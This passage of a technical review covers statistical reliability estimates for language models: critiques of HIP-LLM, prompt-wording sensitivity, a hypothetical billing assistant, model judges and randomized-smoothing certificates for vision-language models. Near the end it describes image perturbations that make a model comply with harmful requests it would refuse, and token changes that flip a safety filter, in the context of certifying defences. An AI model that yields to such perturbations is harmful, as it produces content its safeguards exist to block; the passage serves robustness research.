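A model's true success rate can't be known from real benchmarks, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated a model with a known rate of 58.6%. The simulation had four subdomains with 100 to 1,000 test results each, and a second version had ten times as many results. They compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES and with two Beta-binomial models without pooling, one with uniform priors and one with priors centred on the true values.

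With the smaller samples and the correct usage weights, the median estimate was off by 0.78 percentage points under uniform priors, 0.64 under the well-chosen priors and 1.10 under HiBayES. HIP-LLM, which reports a range of medians, was off by 0.44 to 1.22 points. That range contains the other three errors, so HIP-LLM was no more accurate than the other methods, but it has the advantage of showing how much the estimate depends on the prior.

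The results for the larger samples contain an error. With the correct weights, HIP-LLM's medians run from 57.84% to 57.97%, but its 90% interval starts at 58.32%, and a median can't lie below the fifth percentile. The row for approximate weights has the same error.

The simulation is also a weak test of how much harm wrong weights do. With large samples and uniform priors, replacing the correct weights with dataset sizes changed the estimate by only 0.21 points, and happened to bring it closer to the truth. By contrast, GPT-4o's success rate on the two reading benchmarks changes by 21 points between an 80/20 and a 20/80 mix. A simulation with accuracies that far apart would have been a much better test of the weighting, which is the most important part of HIP-LLM.

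HIP-LLM tested memory effects by putting 300 BoolQ questions to a model in a single session and keeping the whole history. It used the size of this history, which grew to about 201 kilobytes, as a measure of dependence between answers. It then ran its reliability model with BoolQ success rates of 91.5%, 94.0% and 94.5%. The envelopes moved smoothly to the right, and the paper concluded that the method is robust to moderate dependence. But changing the success rate does not test dependence. Answers can depend strongly on one another while the success rate stays at 91.5%, for instance if one misreading early in a session spoils the next twenty answers. The tests would then hold less information than the same number of independent tests, and the envelope should widen. The experiment could not show this widening because it kept the binomial model and changed only the success rate.

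### A category is not a cell

A cell had a single correct label, and the original method ran the classifier on many nearby inputs inside it. The questions in a task category have thousands of different correct answers, and HIP-LLM asks the model each question in only one wording. The calculation therefore doesn't measure whether the model would still succeed if a user phrased the same request differently. The next section covers this problem.

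Another experiment in the HIP-LLM paper shows how varied a category can be. Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of the 257 MBPP problems (121) on the first attempt, although the table of accuracies gives 45.0% for the same test. When it had three attempts and needed only one success, it solved 49.4% (127). If every problem had the same 47.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, three attempts would have solved about 85%. Evidently, either the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, or its three attempts were nearly identical. In both cases, success depends mostly on which problem the user brings.

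HIP-LLM treats every problem in a benchmark as equally likely. As with the short and long programming tasks in the previous section, this matters when the mix of problems users bring differs from the mix in the test set. Changing the weight of the whole category can't correct for users who mostly bring hard problems.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reply to several such objections. They leave the choice of categories to the assessor, who can split "Python" if it seems too coarse. They treat estimating usage as a separate problem with its own literature, and point out that the weights can be updated with new usage data without any new tests. The model works with any clear definition of failure, and they suggest replacing the binary outcome with a score between 0 and 1 where human raters disagree.

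Splitting is the best of these answers, and memory is not an obstacle, since going from 2 to 40 subdomains per domain raised peak use only from 36 to 314 megabytes. The main limit is the number of tests. Dividing the 257 MBPP problems into 20 kinds leaves about 13 in each, few enough for pooling to change the estimates substantially. A kind with 10 successes out of 13 has a raw score of 77%, but with a shared mean of 47% and ν = 50, its estimate drops to 53%. The lower estimate is sensible if the 10 successes were lucky, but badly wrong if this kind of problem really is easier. With so few tests, the result depends mainly on ν.

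The HIP-LLM paper also assumes that domains are independent, arguing that coding and law draw on different skills and training data, so failures in one reveal little about the other. Yet the same network does both, and a model that often ignores instructions will probably do so in a contract as well as in a program. If two domains have equal weight and a standard error of 4 points each, the standard error of the overall estimate is 2.8 points when the errors are independent and 4 points when they are perfectly correlated. Assessors who doubt the assumption can place both domains under a common parent so that they share information. The amount of sharing then again depends on the priors, unless there are enough subdomains to estimate it from the data.

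### Error bars without a usage profile

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a simpler method that needs no priors or categories. It treats the questions of a benchmark as a sample from a larger population. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 55.2% on 1,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points.

Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors here. With four questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3 between answers on the same passage, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 and the margin becomes 4.2 points. HIP-LLM's binomial model has no such correction, and starting each question in a fresh session doesn't help, because the answers still depend on the same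 passage.

Miller also recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose one model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 88%. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be chance. But if the models differ on only 60 questions, with the first right on 40 and the second right on 20, comparing them question by question lowers the standard error to 0.8 points and makes the advantage much more convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) follows the same principle in its software package, evalstats, which does not report statistics on fewer than 15 data points.

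HiBayES keeps the tree of domains and partial pooling but starts from uninformative priors and produces one distribution instead of an envelope. Pooling seems worthwhile when tests are expensive and data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with methods that ignore the grouping of questions and with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. The methods that ignore grouping gave biased estimates. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the estimated effect of a model's reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical models than under the bootstrap.

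Neither Miller nor Luettgau and colleagues include an explicit operational profile. Their intervals describe performance on further questions like those in the benchmark. According to a summary of NIST AI 800-3 on the website Future Ethics, the US standards institute warns against confusing accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy on the wider population they represent. A claim about users must also account for how the tasks they send differ from that population. HIP-LLM provides weights for this, which an assessor could also apply to Miller's estimates. For independent categories, the standard error of the weighted total is the square root of Σ wᵢ² SEᵢ², where wᵢ is category i's share of users' tasks and SEᵢ is the standard error for that category. With hundreds of tests per category, this simple calculation should come close to HIP-LLM's answer.

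### Grouping by difficulty

Categories could also be based on what makes a task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a collection of questions from public benchmarks, each rated for the kinds of knowledge and reasoning it requires. Language models assign the ratings using written rubrics. A separate model learns how a given system's success varies with these ratings and estimates the system's chance of success on a new question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to predict the risk of failure before the system answers.

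Difficulty ratings address the weakness of broad categories. If MBPP mixes problems that a model nearly always solves with problems it nearly never solves, good ratings would separate them, and a change in the mix would change the weights. The assessor could rate a sample of real requests and average the predicted failure probabilities over that sample. This requires a predictor that someone has checked on similar tasks, but not correct answers for the sampled requests.

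However, this approach also produces too many cells. Eleven dimensions of difficulty with five levels each give 5¹¹, or about 49 million, combinations, and no benchmark question would ever fall into most of them. The predictive model has to fill the gaps from neighbouring combinations, much as the classifier's own votes filled the empty cells, but its predictions can be checked against new test results. Errors in the ratings add to the uncertainty. Because a rating describes the task the user wants done, two phrasings of one request can also have identical ratings and still get different answers.

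## Many wordings of one request: a customer-support assistant

Zhao adds a second layer to the description of use to account for differences in phrasing, and illustrates it with an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. The assistant is a language model that reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and retrieves the company's policy documents. It can recommend passing the case to a human but can't change the account. One demand is a whole conversation about one billing dispute. It starts with a new request and ends when the customer has an adequate answer, the assistant escalates the case, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a fixed limit.

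In Zhao's example, the company accepts a version of the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. A serious failure has severity 3 or higher, which might include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account data, or telling customers that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. All the figures in the example are hypothetical.

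### Two layers of use

The operational profile P_u(d) gives the probability that a customer from population u brings demand d. The *within-demand variation model* K_u(x|d) gives the probability that this customer expresses the demand as the concrete input x. The input includes the wording, formatting, language variety, attachment layout and whichever of several valid policy passages the retrieval step supplies.

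Let q(x, d) be the probability that the assistant fails demand d when it receives x. This can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. In a small test of a support agent built on GPT-5.2, *AgentWorld* (2026) found tasks that the agent had passed once but had only a 23% to 50% chance of passing eight times in a row. If the runs are independent, these figures imply a success rate of 83% to 92% per run on those tasks.

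Zhao describes in words how the two layers combine. Written out, the failure probability is

λ = Σ_d P_u(d) Σ_x K_u(x|d) q(x, d)

The inner sum is the failure probability within one demand, and one minus that sum is the demand's *local probabilistic robustness*. Take an invented case with two demands and two ways of asking:

| Demand | Share of disputes | Wording | Share within the demand | Failure probability |
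|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge | 80% | Plain question | 70% | 0.5% |
| Double charge | 80% | Indirect complaint | 30% | 2% |
| Fee after cancelling | 20% | Plain question | 50% | 2% |
| Fee after cancelling | 20% | Indirect complaint | 50% | 8% |

The inner sums are 0.95% for the double charge and 5% for the fee, so λ is 0.8 × 0.95% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.76%. A test with only plain questions would give 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%, less than half the true figure.

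The double sum has a forerunner for classifiers. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defined local probabilistic robustness as the probability that a model's output stays the same when the input x′ comes from a distribution Pr(·|x) confined to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance γ of x. (In the red-and-green game, the small square around a point is a norm ball.) Averaging this over the operational profile gives a measure for the whole model. For text, K_u(·|d) replaces both the distribution and the ball. There is no longer a radius that determines which inputs count as variants, so someone has to decide by meaning. Success also now depends on whether the answer meets the requirement, as in astuteness, rather than whether it matches the model's own output for x, as in the 2025 definition.

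A single request in all its wordings is closer to the original cell than a task category is. The wordings share one set of acceptable answers, so once an expert has decided what the customer should be told, they can grade the assistant's response to any wording against that set.

The assessor decides where one layer ends and the other begins. Regional English, for example, could define separate demands or count as variation within one. Either choice gives the same λ, provided each difference is counted only once. Counting a difference in both layers would repeat the mistake in the MNIST experiment, which counted the frequency of common images twice. An assessor who can draw real conversations at random needs no separate K_u, because the sample already contains the wordings in the right proportions.

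### How much the wording changes

The best-known figure, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). In its tests, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The prompts were few-shot, meaning they included solved examples. As Zhao notes, the result doesn't show how often such differences cause failures in operation. That frequency depends on the formats users encounter. In a support service, developers usually choose the template once, and customers never see it.

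Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the conventional method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged answers, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates; 1.7 points would fit.)

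Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) traced one such scoring failure in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They asked five small models to reason before answering, but their scorer read only the first character of each output. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6% to 14.2% because the outputs began with words such as "Let" or "First". When they searched the same outputs for the stated answer, average accuracy was 75.5%.

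Better scoring removes part of the effect. Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was still right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark. Average accuracy barely changed because the changes went both ways and largely cancelled out. They also cancel out in λ, which depends only on the average over wordings.

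Average accuracy does change when the question itself is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase the questions of four benchmarks and tested 13 models on them. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K as originally worded and 89.7% on average over all versions. Faghih and colleagues call changes of this size modest, which is fair for accuracy, but the failure rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the increase. Annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and confirmed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If the remaining paraphrases changed the answer, they could account for a drop of several points, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged.

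*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems as originally worded. It solved every version of 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version of 99.2%. The gap between these two scores widens as the number of rewordings grows, and there were about 20 per problem across the benchmarks. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all of them only 36% of the time, so a score of 38.2% is compatible with a failure probability of about 5% per wording.

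Results for newer models are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in the decisions of four models across 262 reworded prompts. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on turning operators' requests into service targets and rejecting invalid requests. Rewording lowered the rejection rate in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 points. A billing assistant with the same weakness might grant an unjustified refund it would have refused if the customer had asked less chattily.

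Wording can also cause a failure before the model has read any policy document. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of requests to email assistants. Long-winded requests did harm mainly by making it harder for a keyword-based search to find the relevant email. Indirect requests lowered performance on all three benchmarks, and were still harmful when the search had found the right email.

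The evidence closest to Zhao's example comes from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests customer-service assistants with simulated customers. When the assistant could escalate, it handed over 3.8% of conversations with a neutral customer. With one type of customer, who kept talking after hearing the decision, it handed over 179 of 574 conversations (31.2%), and 152 of these counted as wrong endings. For a whole conversation, K_u therefore has to describe how customers behave from turn to turn as well as how they phrase the opening message.

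### Deciding that two requests are the same

If we build K_u by collecting all messages whose embeddings lie close to that of a known request, it may include different requests. Suppose the known request is "You charged me twice in March." "There's a second payment on my March statement" is the same request in other words. "You charged me twice in May" has nearly all the same words and the same topic, but it concerns a different entry in the account and may need a different answer. A distance threshold loose enough to include the message about the statement may well include the one about May too. Thakur and colleagues give a similar case with durations, where "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes" but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days".

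Two requests can need different answers even when the distance between their embeddings is zero. Two customers who type "Can I still cancel?" send identical texts with identical embeddings, but the correct answers are opposite if the cancellation period has ended for only one of them.

Someone therefore has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because machine-written ones often do not. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human annotators accepted 90% of the 2,429 paraphrases for one benchmark and 84% of the 2,615 for another. Faghih and colleagues used one model to compare the information each version asks for and another to test whether each version logically follows from the other. Thakur and colleagues also used a model to check paraphrases, but did not compare its decisions with human judgement. When they changed the models that wrote the paraphrases, checked them and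 graded the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong dropped from 45.9% to 34.0%.

If 10% of the paraphrases ask something different from the original request and the assistant correctly answers what they ask, the test can record up to ten percentage points of false failures, which would ruin an assessment with a limit of 2.5%. Strict filtering can instead hide real failures, because it also removes the vague and muddled messages that real customers send.

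### When nobody knows the shares

To estimate how often customers use each wording, Zhao suggests looking at how customers edit their own messages, collecting alternative wordings that occur naturally, and asking people to phrase a given request. Simulated customers are a common shortcut, but they can be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), an agent failed 36.4% of its tasks with human users and as few as 22.2% with simulated ones. The simulated users tended to volunteer all the relevant information at once and never got properly frustrated.

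The error also differs between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A K_u from one population can therefore give misleading results for another, even if both have the same billing problems.

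Where the shares remain uncertain, Zhao proposes bounding the robustness over a set of plausible distributions, an idea he takes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. For an image x with label y, they define

NPPR(x, y) = inf_{ω ∈ P} Pr( h(x + ε) = y ), with ε drawn from ω

where h is the classifier, ε is the perturbation, P is the set of distributions under consideration and inf is the greatest lower bound over that set. If the true distribution belongs to P, the actual robustness can't be lower than this. A larger P makes the bound safer but also lower. If P contains every distribution within the allowed perturbations, it includes those that always choose the single worst one, and the measure becomes ordinary worst-case robustness.

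Wang and colleagues estimated the bound by training a random-noise generator to make a fixed classifier fail as often as possible, then sampling from it on test images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network kept 76.29% of its correct answers under this noise. It kept 95% to 97% under three standard kinds of noise and about 3% or fewer under deliberate attacks.

However, the search did not find the true minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the bound, but in their experiments it raised the estimate from 73.25% to 84.17%. For the same network and maximum perturbation, noise that depended only on the label lowered the estimate to 64.88%, below the 76.29% in the main results. An incomplete search makes a model look more robust than it is, so although the estimate is more cautious than one with standard noise, it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

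Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their search needs continuous noise and gradients. With a short list of wording types, though, the same kind of bound for text takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the company in the invented example knows only that indirect complaints make up between 20% and 60% of each demand. Then λ is between 1.28% and 2.24%. Without any limit on the shares, the worst case is that everyone complains indirectly, and λ is 3.2%. The assistant could meet the 2.5% criterion under one assumption and miss it under the other, even with perfectly known failure rates. Guarantees over a declared distribution of prompts, which a later section covers, depend on a similar choice. (Attackers, who pick their words to cause failures, follow no fixed shares and need separate treatment.)

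### Deciding that a conversation has failed

A severity scale prevents an awkward sentence from counting as much as a wrong refund amount, but the company still has to define exactly where severity 3 begins and whether an escalation counts as success. Raters may disagree on both, and their standards may differ from those of customers. Changing the raters or their instructions can change the measured failure rate even when the assistant stays the same. Zhao therefore wants the scoring rules and the judge to have their own version numbers.

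Experts can't read every conversation, so he suggests that they check a sample while rules or a model judge provide preliminary labels for the rest. Model judges are known to favour certain positions, lengths and styles, and the wording of the request can also affect their verdicts. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, can score the same recorded behaviour differently when the instruction is reworded. An indirect complaint might therefore cause errors by both the assistant and its judge. The judge's own prompt matters as well, and good ones are hard to recognise. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether six features of judge prompts, such as length and syntax, predict how well different models agree, and none did better than chance.

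If the judge detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good conversations, the share it reports as failures is

sλ + f(1 − λ)

With λ = 1.8%, s = 80% and f = 1%, the judge's measured failure rate is 2.42%. It misses 0.36 percentage points of real failures and adds 0.98 points of false ones. When failures are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate greatly inflates the measured rate, which would be 3.4% at f = 2%.

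Zhao suggests several statistical models for judge error without settling on one. A simple correction that suits his design is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge labels a large set of N conversations, and experts check a separate random sample of n that the judge has also labelled:

λ̂ = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Jⱼ)

J is 1 if the judge reports a failure and 0 otherwise, and Y is the expert's verdict, coded the same way. The first average is the judge's reported failure rate, and the second estimates the correction that rate needs. In the example, the first is 2.42% and the second is −0.62 points on average, so adding them brings the estimate back to 1.8% on average.

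If N is very large, getting the same precision still requires the experts to read about three quarters as many conversations as they would without a judge. The variance is then roughly that of Y − J divided by n, and the judge and expert disagree on 1.34% of conversations, which is not much lower than the failure rate. Multiplying J by about 0.6 in both averages reduces the reading to a little over half of what it would be without a judge. The method also assumes that the experts are right. If the expert and the judge both mark a plausible but wrong explanation of a fee as correct, the correction doesn't remove that error.

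### An estimate of 1.8% against a limit of 2.5%

In Zhao's example, the final estimate of the serious-failure probability is 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate meets the 2.5% criterion but the bound does not, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. The true rate may still be below 2.5%.

With a perfect judge, 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would produce roughly these figures. To estimate how many conversations are needed, suppose the true rate is 1.8% and the test happens to show exactly that. The usual normal approximation puts the upper bound 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, and this distance must be less than 0.7 percentage points:

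1.645 × √(0.018 × 0.982 / n) < 0.007

This gives n > 976, or about 1,000 conversations. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1,400, because the approximation is too optimistic when failures are rare. Even with 1,400 conversations, the chance of acceptance is only about 50%, because the observed rate exceeds 1.8% by chance about half the time. For an 80% chance of acceptance, the approximation gives about 2,200 conversations.

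A company with only 100 documented disputes might try to reach 1,000 conversations by writing ten versions of each. If it draws m demands from the operational profile and k wordings of each from K_u, the variance of the estimate is

σ²_between/m + σ²_within/(mk)

where σ²_between measures how much the failure probability differs from one demand to another and σ²_within how much the outcome varies within a demand. Extra wordings reduce only the second term. The two variances add up to 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.0177, but the split between them is unknown for this assistant.

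The human check by Hua and colleagues offers a rough guide. They measured how consistently a model was right or wrong on the same question under different templates, using Fleiss' κ, which for such data is approximately the share of the variance that lies between questions. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks. With a share of 70%, an estimate of 1.8% would have these bounds:

| Demands | Wordings of each | Conversations | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
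|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.42 points | 2.49% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.14 points | 3.67% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.11 points | 3.63% |

Writing ten times as many wordings hardly changes the bound. However many the company writes, it needs about 680 different demands to get the bound below 2.5%. To estimate λ, it should spend its budget on new demands and draw one wording at random for each. Testing several wordings of one dispute is still useful for finding which phrasings cause failures.

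Each real conversation provides one natural wording of a dispute, but a new assistant has no real conversations yet. Old chat logs are only a partial substitute, because a customer's second message depends on the first reply. Real disputes also may not be independent, since one faulty invoice run can send hundreds of customers to the assistant with the same problem. A later section covers correlated conversations.

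Zhao presents this as a research agenda and says the scheme has not been validated as a whole. He proposes testing its predictions against later operation, and running controlled studies with known failure rates to check whether the intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. For the billing assistant, the company would predict the failure rate from P_u and K_u before launch, then have experts audit a random sample of conversations from the following months.

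## Local guarantees for models that read images

Images, unlike text, have a natural unit of distance. So for a multimodal model, which reads an image together with a text prompt, an assessor can keep the original neighbourhood, a small region of pixel space around one image. Dong and colleagues estimated how often a classifier errs in such a region. Later work tries to establish the stronger claim that no change within the region can alter the model's output. A bound of this kind, whether proved or established statistically, is called a *certificate*.

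A reliability estimate needs certificates that the model's answers are correct, not just unchanged, in regions where real images occur. Each certificate must take little enough computation that thousands can be produced.

### Formal proofs reach only small transformers

Formal verification computes bounds on the values each layer of a network can take for any input in the region. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, the region contains no adversarial example. If they are too loose to determine this, the tool splits the problem into cases, and the number of cases can become very large.

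*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such tools. Its vision-transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers, with two and three layers. The designers kept them small and simplified their normalisation layers because transformers are hard to verify. The models classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. A tool has 100 seconds per image to prove that the class stays the same when every pixel value may change by up to 1/255, a single brightness level. Another benchmark uses VGG16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks let only one pixel change. By comparison, even a small version of LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images, has 7 billion parameters.

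Many of the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so different software can assign different classes to the same input if it is very close to a class boundary. The organisers run every claimed counterexample in one fixed software version and put those that succeed only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its size matters only for the computing bill. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The assessor makes n copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the output. From the vote count, a binomial confidence bound gives a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is above one half, the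 output stays the same for every image within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

and otherwise the method abstains. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. Reaching p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes 688 copies that all get the same label.

The formula assumes the arrangement of errors that helps an attacker most, in which all the noisy copies with a different label lie beyond a flat boundary, 2.33 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image a distance δ straight towards the boundary reduces this gap by δ/σ standard deviations, so the winning label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example, a move of 0.25 lowers it from 99% to 91%, and a move of 0.58 lowers it to 50%, where the winning label can change.

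The guarantee applies only to the result of a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. Running the network once on the original image gives no guarantee, so to provide this protection, a service has to process many noisy copies of every image users send.

A radius of 0.58 is also very small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by about 0.01, or less than three brightness levels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each can move by less than half a level. Brightening that whole image by 0.05, as a change in cloud cover could, moves it a distance of 19. The certificate doesn't cover the brighter image, though the model may well still handle it correctly.

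A certificate can also hold when the output is wrong. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of labelled test images that the vote classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. This is a worst-case counterpart to astuteness.

### Sorting free answers into classes

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text prompt fixed, adds noise only to the image, and uses an oracle to sort each answer into one of a finite number of classes before counting the votes. Without the oracle, "It's a cat" and "The picture shows a cat" would count as different outcomes and split the vote, so nothing would win a majority.

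The paper describes three ways to sort answers. A second language model can classify answers as harmful or harmless. For a robot, each answer can map to a command such as opening the gripper. In the general case, the oracle compares every new answer with those already seen and adds a vote to the first one with the same meaning. The result is the answer with the most votes.

Their experiments use only the first kind. The attack they defend against, from Qi and colleagues (2024), alters an image so that a model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The answers to all 40 test prompts should be harmless, so the correct class is known in advance. A "harmless" certificate therefore does concern correctness, but only part of it, because a model that needlessly refused to describe a holiday photo would also be harmless.

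Merging answers by meaning covers more tasks but loses this advantage. The largest group of answers may agree on something false, and the certificate then shows only that the wrong answer is stable. The oracle's judgments of "same meaning" also have to be consistent. If it judges answer A equivalent to B and B to C, but not A to C, the groups depend on which answer came first.

### When the oracle is wrong

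Seferis and colleagues prove a correction for an oracle with a known error rate ε below one half. They assume that there are only two types of answer and that the oracle is equally likely to mistake either for the other. If q is the lower bound computed from the oracle's verdicts, then

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

is a valid lower bound for the model's own answers. With q = 0.95 and ε = 0.03, p is 0.979. Random errors in both directions make a lopsided vote look closer than it is, so removing them raises the bound. If ε is unknown, q itself remains valid as long as it exceeds one half. From this they conclude that one can comfortably use the radius with any oracle that errs less than half the time.

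That conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric, and judges often err more in one direction. Suppose the model gives harmful answers on 60% of the noisy copies and the judge misses half of them. The judge then labels 70% of all the answers harmless. Its overall error rate is only 30%, yet with σ = 0.5 and many copies, the method certifies the image as harmless with a radius of about 0.26, although most of the answers are harmful. In the experiments, the judge, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, was given each answer without the request that led to it, which could make some harmful answers seem harmless.

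A safer bound allows for errors in either direction. If at most a share ε of the verdicts is wrong, at least q − ε of the answers belong to the winning class. In the first example this lower bound is 0.92, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.70, compared with 1.01 from the formula above. Without any assumption about the oracle, smoothing guarantees only that the oracle's majority verdict will not change.

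### Fewer samples, smaller radius

Cohen and colleagues needed 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image, which is hardly practical for a model that writes an answer to each. Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for how much radius a smaller number costs. Relative to an unlimited number of copies, the average radius is about

1 − 1.64 z/√n

where z depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 in their experiments. The rule gives 46% of the full radius for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The factor 1.64 is a rough average. By their own formula it is about 1.35 when 90% of the copies agree and 2.8 when 99.9% do.

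On LLaVA 1.6, with σ = 0.5, 100 noisy copies gave about 60% of the radius that 1,000 gave, and about half of the radius that 10,000 gave. Certified accuracy dropped by around 10% and 15% respectively. A second model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, followed the same rule. The measured ratios are close to the 61% and 47% expected if every noisy copy produced a harmless answer. In that case p depends only on the number of copies, so the radius mostly reflects how many copies the assessor sampled. But on one of the four prompts plotted individually, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers and got no certificate.

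### Changing the picture and the words together

An attacker who can alter the image can usually alter the text as well. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for image and text do not guarantee robustness when both are altered, because two changes that are each within their own limit can together change the result of the vote. Its method adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces each token in the part of the prompt open to attack with a random one, with probability 25%. From 10,000 noisy pairs, it estimates how often the model gives the verdict under test. It then assumes that these verdicts all came from the noisy pairs that become least likely after the attack, and takes the verdict's remaining probability as the worst case.

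Researchers certified LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies combinations of image and text as safe or unsafe. They used 400 memes that the model classified as unsafe, even though it classified the picture and the caption as safe when given each separately. Because they selected the memes using the model's own labels, the certificates show that those labels stay the same within the certified range, not that they are correct.

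For an attacker who adds words to the end of the prompt, the average certificate covered about three extra tokens. With one extra token, it allowed an image change of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the image. These averages come from the 100 memes on which at least one method certified something. Counting the other 300 memes as zero lowers the averages to about 0.8 tokens and, with one extra token, an image change of 0.94.

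The large radii are also due in large part to an unusual decision rule. The filter calls an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, and under the paper's confidence bound, four such copies in 10,000 are enough. With σ = 1, an image that looks unsafe in 53% of its copies gets a radius of 3.99 under this rule and 0.08 under a majority vote. Such caution may suit a safety filter, but a few wrong verdicts on noisy copies can cause a false alarm. The certificates cover only "unsafe" verdicts, whereas a filter's failure probability includes safe images that it blocks.

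When the attacker may change any token instead of adding some at the end, the average certificate covers a third of a token. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe or a safe one unsafe. As with "may" and "may not", counting tokens produces a region whose members don't all have the same correct answer.

### Certifying the encoder alone

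In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, but not the language model. They average the encoder's output over noisy copies of an image. They then prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between an altered image's average and the clean image's features. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and they count an image as protected if the similarity stays above 0.5. For CLIP, an encoder trained to place images near their captions, the average certified radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.10. Adding a trained denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it raised the radius to 0.46.

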